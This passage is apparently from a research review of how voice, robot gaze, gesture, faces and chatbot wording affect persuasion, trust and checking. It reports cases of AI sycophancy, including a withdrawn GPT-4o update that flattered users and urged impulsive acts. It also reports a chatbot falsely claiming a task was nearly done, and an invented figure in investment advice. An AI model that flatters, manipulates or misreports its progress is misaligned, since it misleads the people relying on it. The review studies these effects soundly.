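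The researchers told the model to support one of the two positions "if tenable", or gave it no position. They never told it to persuade anyone. In the table, a negative shift means people moved towards "not far enough" compared with the control group.

| Position given to the model | People | Shift in opinion | Conversations where it offered new evidence | Conversations where it addressed the person's reasons |
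|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 164 | −0.37 ($p = 0.011$) | 73% | 74% |
| "Not far enough" | 151 | −0.96 ($p < 0.001$) | 98% | 85% |
| "Too far" | 137 | +0.38 ($p = 0.002$) | 88% | 52% |

The largest shift is equivalent to almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as written conversations moved opinions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where the models had instructions to persuade. The comparison is rough because the topics and models differed.

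When the model argued "not far enough", people who initially disagreed with it moved further than those who already agreed. For each extra point towards "too far" in someone's first answer, the shift was a quarter of a point larger. This may be partly because people who started near 0, the "not far enough" end of the scale, had little room to move, although the main results stayed much the same when the researchers left out people with extreme opinions.

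#### A shift without an assigned position

The shift in the first row matters most for ordinary assistants, which usually have no instructions to take a side. Frantzi and colleagues think GPT-4o has a built-in leaning towards the feminist position, which could explain the shift. People may also give more socially approved answers after discussing a sensitive subject with a partner who responds. The control group spoke aloud, but to nobody, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out social pressure.

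Which of these explanations is right also affects how to interpret the other two rows. Frantzi and colleagues conclude that the model was more persuasive when its assigned position matched its own leaning. The transcripts offer some support for this. When the model argued "too far", it hedged in 89% of conversations, compared with 56% to 66% in the other two groups, and it changed the subject about twice as often. It addressed the reasons of 92% of people who agreed with it but 24.5% of those who disagreed.

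But suppose that simply having a conversation moved everyone 0.37 points towards "not far enough". Compared with the group whose model had no position, the model then moved people 0.59 points when it argued "not far enough" and 0.75 points when it argued "too far", so it would have been no less persuasive on the side where it was evasive. If the 0.37-point shift instead came from what the model said when it had no position, this comparison is wrong, because a model that argued "too far" wouldn't have made the same points. Frantzi and colleagues point out that good arguments for "too far" may also be harder to find, whatever the model's leaning.

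Dropout is a smaller concern. About 29% of the people who passed the first attention check are missing from the final sample, and the researchers believe most were lost to technical problems. Dropout rates didn't differ significantly between the groups, although the difference was close to significant ($p = 0.064$).

#### Sycophancy and satisfaction

Frantzi and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check the transcripts for sycophancy. They counted a conversation as sycophantic if the assistant did at least two of several things, such as praising the person excessively or dropping its objections when the person resisted. By that standard, 98% of conversations were sycophantic when the assistant had no position and 87% when it had one.

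People whose conversations were sycophantic reported that the arguments were closer to their own beliefs (by 2.65 points on an 11-point scale), that they felt better afterwards (1.90 points) and that the conversation was more persuasive (1.70 points). But sycophancy had no detectable association with how their opinions changed ($b = -0.05$, $p = 0.84$). The three groups also rated the conversations as about equally persuasive, although their opinions had changed by quite different amounts. People's ratings of how persuasive an assistant was are therefore a poor measure of how much it influenced them.

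These results don't rule out that flattery persuades people. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic, so the estimate is imprecise. With its standard error of 0.25, sycophancy could plausibly have moved opinions by half a point in either direction, which is more than the effect of the model with no position. Opposite effects might also have cancelled out. If flattery made the model more persuasive whichever side it argued, it would have lowered people's answers in one group and raised them in the other, and the average would be close to zero.

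The association with satisfaction has the same weakness as Jones and colleagues' result on flattery, because Frantzi and colleagues didn't randomly assign sycophancy either. People who already agreed with the model would probably have enjoyed the conversation more anyway.

#### What the voice contributed

The experiment shows that an AI can change opinions in speech, even when it has to be brief. The researchers limited each reply to 125 tokens, or roughly 90 words, which is less than a third of the length of the messages from Hackenburg and colleagues' unrestricted AI. Everyone who talked to the model heard the same cheerful synthetic voice, and nobody had the conversation in writing, so the experiment can't show whether the voice affected how persuasive the model was.

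*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested both speech and text, but the spoken group had only 24 people. GPT-5 argued against each person's view on propositions such as "Social media are making people stupid" in four turns. The control group discussed an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Both the spoken and written conversations changed people's beliefs significantly more than the control conversations did ($p = 0.002$ for speech).

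Moore and colleagues compared each group with the control group but did not compare speech with text. Their figures imply that the control group had only nine people. A direct comparison between the 24 people in the spoken group and the 32 who discussed similar propositions in writing would also have been weak. It would have reliably detected only differences of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more, which is very large for a change of medium. People in the spoken group could also read a transcript on the screen as they talked, so they did not have to rely on listening alone.

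Their method would suit a larger test, though. They asked people for their belief after every message, and found that about half barely changed it, while the others changed it a lot early on and then drifted partway back. If a confident voice works mainly as a first impression, its effect should appear in the first answer or two and then fade, so a study that measures belief only at the end could miss it.

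### The same answer in speech and in writing

To isolate the effect of a voice, an experimenter has to give some people the words in writing and others the same words in speech. Several studies do something like this, but most of their results are about what people think of the assistant rather than how people act.

In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz (2024) ran two experiments comparing how credible people find information from a smart speaker and written information. Utz says that voice assistants' conversational style makes them seem more credible. She suggests that this is partly because people in conversation normally assume that what they hear is true and don't ask for sources. She also suggests that speech is harder to process because listeners can't go back over it to look for inconsistencies. According to IWM's *Dissertation on credibility in voice assistants successfully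 defended* (2026), a notice from Gaiser's research institute about her doctoral work, smart speakers often give no visible source. Users therefore can't check one of the main things they would look at in a list of search results.

The second reason suggests that speech could make people worse at catching errors, which could change whether the user in the earlier example checks an answer. Checking was worth 9 pence to her when she could catch 90% of errors. If she heard the answer and could catch only 50% of errors, checking would be worth 5 pence. She would then skip a check that took 6 pence worth of effort, but she would have made the same check if she were reading. Her trust in the AI is the same in both cases, so a trust rating wouldn't reveal the difference.

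In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Cohn and colleagues had 2,165 Americans interact with a simulated chatbot that either only wrote its answers or also spoke them. People attributed more human characteristics to it when it spoke. If people respond socially to such a machine, as Fogg's account predicts, they may find it more persuasive, but people don't necessarily trust a machine because it seems human. *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022) compares voice and text assistants and proposes that human-likeness and mental effort both explain differences in their persuasiveness. These could have opposite effects, since a voice may make an assistant more persuasive by making it seem human, but less persuasive because a long spoken argument is hard to follow.

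The best evidence on behaviour comes from research by Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav, described in an article from Stanford's business school. The researchers gave people the same product recommendations either in writing or in computer-generated speech that sounded like a smart speaker. The spoken recommendations were more influential for every product the article mentions, including brownies, blenders and beer. Levav found this surprising because the advice was the same in both forms.

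This result shows compliance rather than overreliance, because a choice of beer can't be wrong in the way a belief about a medical fact can. Bilgic and Mooney's promotion test, in which people would rate the beer again after drinking it, could show whether hearing the voice had led them to expect too much. The equivalent test for factual questions would give people right and wrong answers in both forms and count how often they followed each.

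A comparison of spoken and written advice also has to keep the source the same. *Effects of voice assistant recommendations on consumer behaviour* compares voice assistants' recommendations with consumers' written reviews, so a difference between them could come from the voice or from the advice coming from a machine rather than a person. People judge speakers by their accent and apparent age too, so a result for one synthetic voice may not apply to another.

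*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability* (2026) reports that spoken explanations produced better-calibrated trust, while written ones conveyed information more efficiently. These results come from a simulation with no human listeners, so they depend on assumptions about how people respond to speech, which is what the other experiments study.

In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), participants shared control of a task with a robot that showed its plan visually or described it in sound. They rated the visual feedback as more helpful for understanding the plan and said they trusted the robot more when they had it ($p = 0.001$ for both). Visual feedback isn't necessarily text, so the study doesn't directly compare speech and writing. It may be easier to see where a robot is about to move than to hear about it.

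## Experiments with gesture, gaze and faces

A robot or an animated character can look at its listener, point, smile and hesitate visibly. *Designing Embodied Cues for Dialogue with Robots* (Mutlu, 2011) cites strong evidence from research on human communication that such cues, used well, improve learning, rapport and persuasion. According to *Combining Robotic Persuasive Strategies* (Ham, Cuijpers and Cabibihan, 2015), they might do this by directing a listener's attention and making the speaker easier to understand. Either effect would be a legitimate way to help someone follow a robot's reasons. But a steady gaze might also just make the robot harder to refuse, so that people accept more of its answers, whether right or wrong. Most experiments with robots measure only whether people were persuaded, so they can't distinguish these possibilities.

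### Gaze and gesture

*Designing persuasive robots* (Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu, 2012) reports an early experiment in which 32 participants ranked items by how useful they would be for survival, and a robot suggested changes to the ranking. The robot used expressive vocal cues, bodily cues such as gaze and gesture, both, or neither. Participants followed its suggestions more when it used these cues than when it used none, and bodily cues were more persuasive than vocal ones.

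This suggests that a robot's body may matter more than its voice, but the evidence is weak. The experiment had only about eight people for each version of the robot, so a comparison between two versions could reliably detect only differences of about one and a half standard deviations or more. That would be a very large effect for a change of manner, so the real effect is probably smaller than the measured one. The experiment also measured only compliance.

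Ham and colleagues separated gaze from gesture. They programmed a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to tell Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf to two listeners at a time. They had filmed a professional actor telling the story and copied his gestures and gaze. Some listeners saw the robot use both, and others saw only one or neither. A robot without gaze looked at a point between the two listeners throughout. (Nao's eyes are lights that can't move, so it "gazed" by turning its head.)

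Afterwards, listeners rated the lying boy from −3 to +3 on nine scales, such as bad to good and dislikable to likable. The moral of the fable is that lying is wrong, so a lower rating means the robot was more persuasive.

| Average rating of the lying boy | No gaze | Gaze |
|---|---|---|
| No gestures | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Gestures | 0.95 | 0.07 |

Ham and colleagues conclude that gaze made the robot more persuasive ($p = 0.03$) and that gestures helped only in combination with gaze. The table supports a narrower conclusion. Gaze made no significant difference when the robot didn't gesture, and the ratings moved slightly in the wrong direction, so the benefit of gaze comes entirely from when the robot also gestured (the bottom row). Adding gestures to gaze lowered the rating from 0.45 to 0.07, but this difference wasn't significant either ($p = 0.10$).

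Of the four robots, only the one that gestured while staring at a spot between its listeners was clearly less persuasive than the others. A robot that neither gestured nor looked at its listeners was about as persuasive as one that copied the actor's whole performance. This fits poorly with social agency theory, which predicts that each additional social cue makes a robot more persuasive. Perhaps listeners found it odd that a robot would gesture while telling them a story but not look at them.

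The ratings also measure persuasion only indirectly. Several of the nine scales are about how likable or pleasant the boy is, and lively gestures could make him more appealing without making anyone approve of lying. Ham and colleagues excluded 16 of their 64 participants for misjudging whether the robot had looked at them, but they report the same pattern with everyone included.

#### What to compare gaze with

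Two earlier studies disagreed about whether a robot's gaze helps memory, possibly because the robots differed in where they looked when they weren't looking at the participant. According to Ham and colleagues, Mutlu's team found that people remembered a story better when the robot storyteller looked at them more, while van Dijk and colleagues found that gestures helped memory but gaze didn't. Ham and colleagues suggest that the robot in the first study may have looked at another listener instead, and that people may have paid less attention because it was ignoring them. In the second study, the robot looked away in an arbitrary direction. If so, the first result shows that being ignored harms memory rather than that eye contact improves it.

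A robot's gaze can also put pressure on people. In Stanton and Stevens's *Robot Pressure* (2014), people worked with a humanoid robot on a visual tracking task and could ask for its opinion. When the robot looked at them, they answered faster, and they trusted its opinion more on difficult decisions but less on easy ones. Their performance improved on the easier trials and worsened on the difficult ones. Stanton and Stevens compare this to the effect of an audience, which tends to help people with tasks they find easy and hinder them with tasks they find hard.

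The robot's gaze made people more trusting and less accurate when the question was difficult. This is a problem for a robot that explains its answers, because difficult questions are the ones that people most need to think about carefully.

Ham and colleagues see their result on gaze as a replication of work by Shinozawa and colleagues, in which a robot influenced people's decisions more when it moved its eyes or head towards the person. The finding that gaze can persuade therefore has some independent support, but Stanton and Stevens's results suggest that the effect depends on the task. There is less support for the idea that gestures need gaze to be effective. *Making Robots Persuasive* (2011) also tested gaze and gestures together, but it seems to be an earlier report of the same experiment. None of these later experiments compared a robot's body with its voice, so they don't test Chidambaram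 and colleagues' other main result.

### A robot that argues for its answer

*Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025) reports an experiment in which a robot gave reasons for an answer, which is closer to an explanation than telling a fable is. Forty Swedish secondary school students answered eight true-or-false questions about electric circuits, a topic they had covered in class. Each student worked alone with a Furhat, a robot head with an animated face projected onto a mask. The student gave a first answer, the robot said whether it agreed and presented four arguments, and the student gave a final answer. The robot argued for the right answer on six questions and for the wrong one on two, and students weren't told which.

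Students disagreed with the robot 139 times and switched to its answer in 117 of those cases. They switched 88% of the time when the robot was right (83 of 94) and abandoned a correct answer 76% of the time when it was wrong (34 of 45). The difference between these rates, which measures how well students discriminated between right and wrong advice, was about 13 points. This is almost the same as in the data pooled by Berger and colleagues, but people in those studies gave up correct answers only 20% of the time.

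Even the 13-point gap is hard to interpret, because the robot was wrong only on the two easiest questions. Students may have resisted more because they knew the material, not because the arguments were worse.

The robot's face and body may not explain why these students were so easily persuaded. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, students who were unsure of their answers and received no feedback switched about 90% of the time after a written conversation with an AI. González-Oliveras and colleagues' students reported that, on average, they had been neither certain nor uncertain before the robot convinced them. All of them talked to the robot, so the experiment can't show how many would have switched after reading the same four arguments on a screen.

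#### A certain face

On four of the questions, the researchers also varied how certain the robot seemed. The certain version spoke 10% faster than the neutral one, smiled openly, looked directly at the student and used words such as "evidently". The uncertain version spoke 10% more slowly, paused, tilted its head, half closed its eyes and added phrases such as "I think". In a separate survey, 59 people who watched short clips could tell the three versions apart. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average ratings of the robot's certainty were 5.50 for the certain version, 4.45 for the neutral one and 2.86 for the uncertain one.

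| Robot seemed | Students switched to its answer | Number of disagreements implied by the totals |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 94.4% | 17 of 18 |
| Neutral | 82.6% | 19 of 23 |
| Uncertain | 71.4% | 10 of 14 |

González-Oliveras and colleagues report a significant difference between the certain and uncertain robots ($p = 0.001$), using a model that controlled for the students' ability and the difficulty of the questions. This result depends heavily on the model because the counts are so small. One student resisted the certain robot, and there were four cases of resistance to the uncertain one. An exact test of those counts, without controls, gives a $p$ of about 0.14. The effect is in the same direction as in the experiments on written hedges, which makes it more believable than these numbers alone would.

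The robot was right on all four questions where its certainty varied, and it always used the neutral manner when it was wrong. The results therefore show that an uncertain manner may lead students to reject correct answers, but not whether a certain manner leads them to accept more wrong ones. The experiment also changed the robot's words, voice and face together, so the effect could have come entirely from the words.

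Students mostly followed the robot whether it was right or wrong, but they seem to have had some idea of when it was wrong. After the session, they tended to say it had been more convincing on the questions where it was right than on those where it was wrong.

Students who used language models more often were more likely to follow the robot's wrong answers ($p = 0.038$). González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI may make people more susceptible to its errors. But the questionnaire had more than twenty questions, so one or two results this strong would be likely by chance. Frequent users might also differ from other students in how much they like the subject or how confident they are.

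#### Authority

A robot can be less persuasive when it takes a position of authority, which is different from acting confident. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (2021), Saunderson and Nejat had a robot try to change people's answers in difficult attention and memory tasks. The robot was more persuasive when it acted as a peer than when it acted as an authority figure, and when it offered financial rewards than when it threatened penalties.

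Saunderson and Nejat suggest that people may not accept a robot as a legitimate authority, may find its behaviour domineering, or may feel that it threatens their autonomy. The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right. This matters for designers because a robot could become a legitimate authority in time, for example if a hospital gave it a recognised role, but that wouldn't help if people dislike being told what to do by a machine. The result fits Okoso and colleagues' finding that an authoritative tone in writing produced no more agreement than a neutral one.

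### Faces that look trustworthy or sorry

The shape of a robot's face can affect how much people trust it, even though it has no bearing on whether the robot's answers are right. People judge the trustworthiness of human faces in less than a tenth of a second, and these judgements can influence serious decisions. *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness* (Barrow and Moore, 2025) cites research in which courts found babyfaced defendants guilty less often.

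Barrow and Moore tested whether a babyface would make a robot seem more trustworthy. They showed 32 people eight versions of a Furhat robot's face, with large or small eyes, round or narrow eyes, and thick or thin eyebrows. Participants rated how much they trusted each version and then played a trust game with it. The player gives any number of tokens to a partner, the tokens multiply, and the partner decides how many to return, so giving more is riskier. Participants didn't find out what each robot returned, so they could judge it only by its appearance.

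People gave higher ratings to robots with round eyes than to those with narrow eyes, and invested more with them ($p = 0.001$ for both). Larger eyes didn't increase trust in the robots, although large eyes are a main feature of a babyface. Some participants called the large eyes "alien in appearance". The effect of thin eyebrows on the ratings fell just short of significance ($p = 0.055$), and they had no detectable effect on investment.

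The visibility of the eyes may explain part of the effect on ratings. Among robots with small eyes, those with round eyes scored 4.47 out of 7 on average and those with narrow eyes 3.56. Among robots with large eyes, the averages were closer, at 4.15 for round eyes and 3.94 for narrow ones. Barrow and Moore point out that the small, narrow eyes were barely visible, so people may have distrusted a face because they couldn't see where it was looking. But the investments didn't show this pattern.

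This is one of the clearer demonstrations that a robot's appearance can change behaviour as well as ratings, but the stakes were small, since participants played for a chance to win one of two £25 vouchers. Each person also saw all eight faces in turn, which would have drawn attention to the eyes. Someone who uses the same robot every day has no other faces to compare it with, and will soon have better evidence than its face of whether to trust it.

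#### After a mistake

Expressions can also affect trust in a robot that people have already seen fail. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks based on construction work. In one, the robot fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in a storage area. After a success, it showed a glad face and gave a short confirmation. After a failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

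Trust ratings rose after successes and dropped sharply after failures. The apology recovered 44% of the lost trust in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. With a 44% recovery, trust that had fallen from 80 to 50 on a 100-point scale would rise to about 63.

The robot hadn't yet done anything to show that it would count correctly next time. A person's apology can be good evidence of future behaviour, since people who regret a mistake often try harder. A robot that displays a sad face after every failure gives no such evidence unless the failure also changes how it works. Without such a change, the apology increases trust but not reliability, and people may be too ready to follow the next wrong count.

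Most of the recovery after the apology was in participants' ratings of how well the robot interacted and communicated. Ratings of its competence recovered only partly, and ratings of its autonomy changed least. The overall figures of 44% and 38% may therefore overstate how far people regained confidence in the robot's work. The display combined a sad face, a voice and a verbal apology, so the face may not have contributed much. Some of the recovery may also have come from time passing or from answering the same questions again.

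#### Faces beside written advice

Adding a face to a chatbot costs a company much less than building a robot. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested human-like presentation with panels of three AI advisers. Participants made 50 predictions about strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether people on a speed date would want to meet again. For each prediction, they gave a first answer, read each AI's advice and written explanation, and gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time. In the human-like version, the AIs had names, photographs of real people and a conversational tone.

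| | Plain panel | Human-like panel |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the panel's answer: income | 64% | 63% |
| Switched: reoffending | 40% | 41% |
| Switched: dating | 45% | 52% |
| Kept a right answer when the panel was wrong: income | 38% | 43% |
| Kept a right answer: reoffending | 68% | 74% |
| Kept a right answer: dating | 58% | 56% |

None of these differences was significant, and the human-like version didn't change accuracy either. A separate check had confirmed that people saw the advisers with names and faces as more human-like, so a failure to notice the difference doesn't explain the null result.

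The experiment could still have missed a fairly large effect. With about 30 people in each group, it would reliably detect a difference in switching only if the difference was around 18 percentage points or more. Tsuchiya and Baba also didn't randomly assign people to the plain and human-like groups. They recruited the human-like group later and compared it with the data they already had from the plain group. The faces were static photographs beside text, and might have had more influence if they had moved and spoken.

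Two of the 30 comparisons were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. In the income task, people with human-like advisers felt more strongly that they had made the decision themselves, and in the dating task they thought the AI could save them more effort. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that human-like features reduce the authority people give machines on numerical questions, which would fit the machine heuristic.

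Agreement among the advisers seemed to matter much more than whether they had faces. In the income task, people switched to a plain panel's answer 84% of the time when it was unanimous, but to the majority's answer only 44% of the time when one adviser dissented. When the unanimous panel was wrong, people kept their own right answer only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when a wrong panel was split. A provider could easily produce a unanimous panel by running several copies of one model, but their agreement would be little evidence that they were right.

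### The uncanny valley

Designers often make a robot or an avatar more human-like to increase trust, but this can also make people uncomfortable. In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like machines more as they become more human-like, until the machines look almost human. Liking then drops sharply, a dip he called the uncanny valley, and recovers only when the machine is nearly indistinguishable from a person.

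The uncanny valley is hard to test. An experimenter who shows people one cartoon, one eerie android and one human can't tell whether the android seems eerie because it is almost human or because it looks ill. Mori's own examples included corpses and zombies, which people may find disturbing because they are reminders of death, not because they look almost human. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) describes stricter standards. Researchers should use at least three levels of human-likeness, and preferably five or more. They should have people rate how human each figure looks, measure eeriness directly, and show that people's feelings towards the figures drop between the middle of the scale and the human end.

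Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of the uncanny valley and trust. Many found that eeriness reduced trust, while others found no significant effect. Several didn't produce an uncanny valley, so they couldn't show how it affects trust. Most of the 53 studies used still images or imaginary scenarios with little real-time interaction, and most measured trust with ratings.

The review suggests that the effect may depend on whether an agent's appearance, voice and behaviour match. A realistic face with a mechanical voice could be more disturbing than a simple face with the same voice. Human-likeness can also reduce trust because people may expect a robot that looks human to understand them as a human would, and feel let down when it doesn't. A less realistic face might prevent this disappointment.

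#### Eerie advisers that people still follow

People may take advice from an adviser they find eerie. In Patel and MacDorman's *Sending an Avatar to Do a Human's Job* (2015), 426 American undergraduates considered an ethical dilemma about whether to disclose sensitive information, then watched an authority figure give advice. Some saw a recording of a real person, and others saw a computer-animated double, with either smooth or jerky movements. Students found the animated version significantly eerier. The advice changed their opinions, and whether the figure was animated or moved jerkily made no detectable difference to this.

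The dilemma was hypothetical, so students who found the adviser unpleasant had little reason to resist its advice. People who can choose their adviser might avoid an eerie one altogether, and an experiment that makes everyone watch would not show this. Still, the experiment shows that discomfort does little to protect people from bad advice, at least over a few minutes.

Alipour and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Kulms and Kopp in which people tended to report more trust in an adviser that looked more human-like, but whether they relied on its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was. Salem and colleagues (2013) found that people liked a robot more when it gestured, even if its gestures only partly matched what it was saying. By contrast, Ham and colleagues found that gaze and gestures changed listeners' judgements of a robot's story but had no detectable effect on their ratings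 of the robot.

A company that tests a new face by asking customers whether they like or trust it could therefore reject a face that does no harm, or approve one that leads people to follow more bad advice.

### Robots that explain their own decisions

Suppose a hospital robot recommends one of two appointments and explains why, looking at the patient and gesturing towards a calendar. To find out whether the gestures affect the patient's judgement, researchers would need to compare the same explanation with and without them, and include some wrong recommendations. Such experiments seem to be very rare. The robots in the studies by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ham and colleagues made suggestions or told a story, and González-Oliveras and colleagues' robot argued for answers the researchers had chosen.

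Few experiments involve a robot that gives a structured argument. González-Oliveras and colleagues cite a 2022 review that identified 54 studies of persuasion by robots, only one of which partly addressed structured argumentation. Most of the studies examined cues such as emotion and assertiveness. Researchers therefore know something about whether a friendly or forceful robot can get people to comply, but very little about whether its manner changes how people weigh its reasons.

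*Botson* (Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues, 2026) compared a small talking robot with a voice-only version of ChatGPT in a pilot study. Both used the same language model, GPT-4o. With each of the robot's replies, the model also picks one of five labels (greeting, happy, sad, serious or dance), and the robot performs the matching gesture. Six people used both systems to help them with a small crossword.

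The six participants rated the voice assistant as more helpful than the robot (4.33 against 2.83 out of 5), but on average they trusted the two equally to give correct or useful answers. Half found the robot more fun. Six people are too few to support any conclusion about gestures, and the robot differed from the voice assistant in more than having a body. Its voice was more mechanical, its replies were limited to about 30 words, and users had to press a button before speaking.

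As with synthetic voices, the robot's manner doesn't depend on how likely its answer is to be right. The model labels the mood of its reply, so the robot can look happy while giving a wrong crossword answer.

In the older Wizard of Oz method, used in many experiments, a hidden operator controls the robot. Vonschallen and colleagues consider this useful for studying how people respond to a particular behaviour, because the operator can repeat it for every participant. But it can't show which gestures and arguments a robot with a language model would produce by itself. Such a robot may give different responses to the same question, and researchers can influence its behaviour only indirectly, through its instructions, its training or the information it has, so they would have to record what it did with each participant as well as how the participant responded.

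Effects seen when people first use a system may also fade with familiarity, as with written tone. This is a bigger worry for robots because most people have never talked to one. Ham and colleagues' robot spoke for less than three minutes, and its listeners may have paid attention to its movements because they were unusual, or may have been too busy watching them to follow the story.

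## Observations of chatbots in everyday use

Most experiments so far have been short, and wrong choices had little or no consequence for participants. Conversation logs, interviews, surveys and medical records cover people who use chatbots for months and act on the answers. But nobody assigned these people to different kinds of answer, so differences in their behaviour may have other causes. In most cases, nobody knows whether the answers were right either.

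### How often people question an answer

Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The conversations came from two collections, one of chats that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had shared publicly, and one of ChatGPT conversations whose users had agreed to take part.

A language model labelled a user's message "checking" if it asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?"), "challenging" if it disputed the answer or offered a correction, and "accepting" if the user carried on. About a quarter of the pairs didn't qualify, because the answer made no checkable claim or the user didn't respond to it. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the other 368,644 pairs.

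That figure doesn't measure how often people verify answers, because the logs don't show whether someone opened another website. "Accepting" therefore includes people who looked the answer up and confirmed it. The study also leaves out the last answer in each conversation, because no message follows it, although the user may have acted on that answer. On the other hand, a user who asks "Are you sure?" is checking the claim only with the system that made it. The labels are imperfect too. One reviewer agreed with 89% of a sample of "checking" labels and 92% of "challenging" ones, but nobody estimated how many such messages the model had missed.

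The table shows how often each response followed certain features of an answer, adjusted for topic, length, model and position in the conversation. A figure of 1.10 for checking means that if users normally check 20 answers for every 100 they accept, they check 22 when the feature is present.

| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
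| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Mention of research, experts or another authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Expression of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Expression of confidence | 0.96 (not significant) | 1.08 |

Hedges, which clearly affected reliance in experiments, made little difference here. Users may have learned to ignore them because they are so common; Grok expressed uncertainty in 62% of its answers. Confident wording didn't detectably discourage users from checking, and they challenged confident answers slightly more often. People may object to an answer because it is unhelpful rather than because they doubt its facts, as the large figures for refusals illustrate.

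Answers with a web address also had high figures (1.73 for checking and 1.86 for challenging, in a version of the analysis with cruder controls). This is probably because sceptical users ask for sources, receive links and remain sceptical, rather than because links make people suspicious. It is impossible to tell from the logs which explanation is right, and the same problem affects every row of the table.

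Biswas and Lin detected a mention of research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of answers, but a web address in only 1.33%. The real gap is probably smaller, because the saved records may omit sources that users saw on the screen, and a small audit found that a third of the detected mentions were false detections. A chatbot that often appeals to evidence without showing it is still a concern, because citations increased trust in wrong answers in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

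The user and the topic seem to have mattered more than wording. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned at least 71% of answers. These conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%), perhaps because faulty code often fails as soon as someone runs it. Users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next. But when Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, this gap shrank to between −3 and +8 points, depending on the method. Most of the original gap therefore reflects differences between conversations. In the search experiment on warm wording, too, checking was mostly a personal habit.

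### What people say about trust and checking

Surveys can cover the checking people do outside the chatbot, which logs don't record. According to Podcasting Today's *AI becoming part of search but trust remains with traditional engines*, 77% of people in one survey trusted traditional search engines and 31% trusted AI. Most users said they checked other sources or followed the chatbot's links before making a decision. This is a brief trade report, and people may overstate how careful they are. In the search experiment, about a third of participants never consulted an ordinary website.

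Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that about half (49%) used chatbots. Of these users, 42% had sought medical advice from one and 20% had sought emotional support or advice. Most (58%) thought chatbots made them better informed, while 10% thought chatbots made them less informed. The published questions don't cover how often users check an answer.

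Among people who didn't use chatbots, 45% said distrust of the chatbots' accuracy was a major reason, and another 30% said it was a minor one. Many of the most distrustful people are therefore missing from chatbot logs, and studies of regular users will tend to find people who tolerate chatbots' mistakes.

### Why people keep using a chatbot that makes mistakes

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, nearly all recruited as daily users. Between April and July 2025, participants recorded examples of their AI use, and researchers interviewed them at home or at work for about two hours. Some interviews included a friend or relative, whose account the researchers could compare with the participant's.

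Participants most often reported that AI made them feel more capable, and errors rarely put them off. Rhonda, a business owner (all names are pseudonyms), asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, which she credited with helping her leave a religious cult. A chatbot gave Sal, a medical student, investment advice based on an invented figure. He laughed it off, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

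Beacock and colleagues argue that the usual theories of trust in machines can't explain this. In those theories, people need a machine to be fairly reliable before they will use it, and their trust grows with each success and falls with each failure. These participants seemed to weigh errors against how much the chatbot did for them overall.

Reliability may matter less for whether people keep using a chatbot than designers assume, and still matter a great deal for whether they believe an answer. The interviews were about continued use. A salesman called Teddy switched to a rival chatbot when ChatGPT got stuck on a task, but ChatGPT remained his default. In a laboratory experiment, Jones and colleagues measured whether students accepted a particular answer. When the students received feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times lost much of its influence.

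Sal's case also shows that someone can distrust a chatbot without being careful when using it. He said he had never trusted the chatbot, and he would have scored as a sceptic on a trust questionnaire, yet he noticed the invented figure only after a long exchange.

The manner of the replies seems to have helped people feel capable. Sheilagh, a musician, valued her chatbot's reminders of her good qualities and said it felt invested in her growth. If reassurance makes people feel more capable, a warm manner could keep them using an inaccurate system without making them trust it more, and an experiment that measured only trust would not detect this. The effect wasn't always pleasant. Lila, who already doubted herself, spent hours redrafting emails because she assumed whatever ChatGPT wrote was better than her own work.

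People who had quit after a bad error weren't in the sample, so the study can't show how common Rhonda's reaction is. It also can't show whether participants became more capable. One woman attributed her pay rise to AI, but she might have got it anyway. Beacock and colleagues, whose research was funded by Google, acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory and that AI use could weaken people's skills over time.

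### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Companies can measure whether users like a reply far more easily than whether it helped them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some of these changes were in manner, but urging users to act on impulse was a change in content. Models that researchers trained to be warm showed the same mixture.

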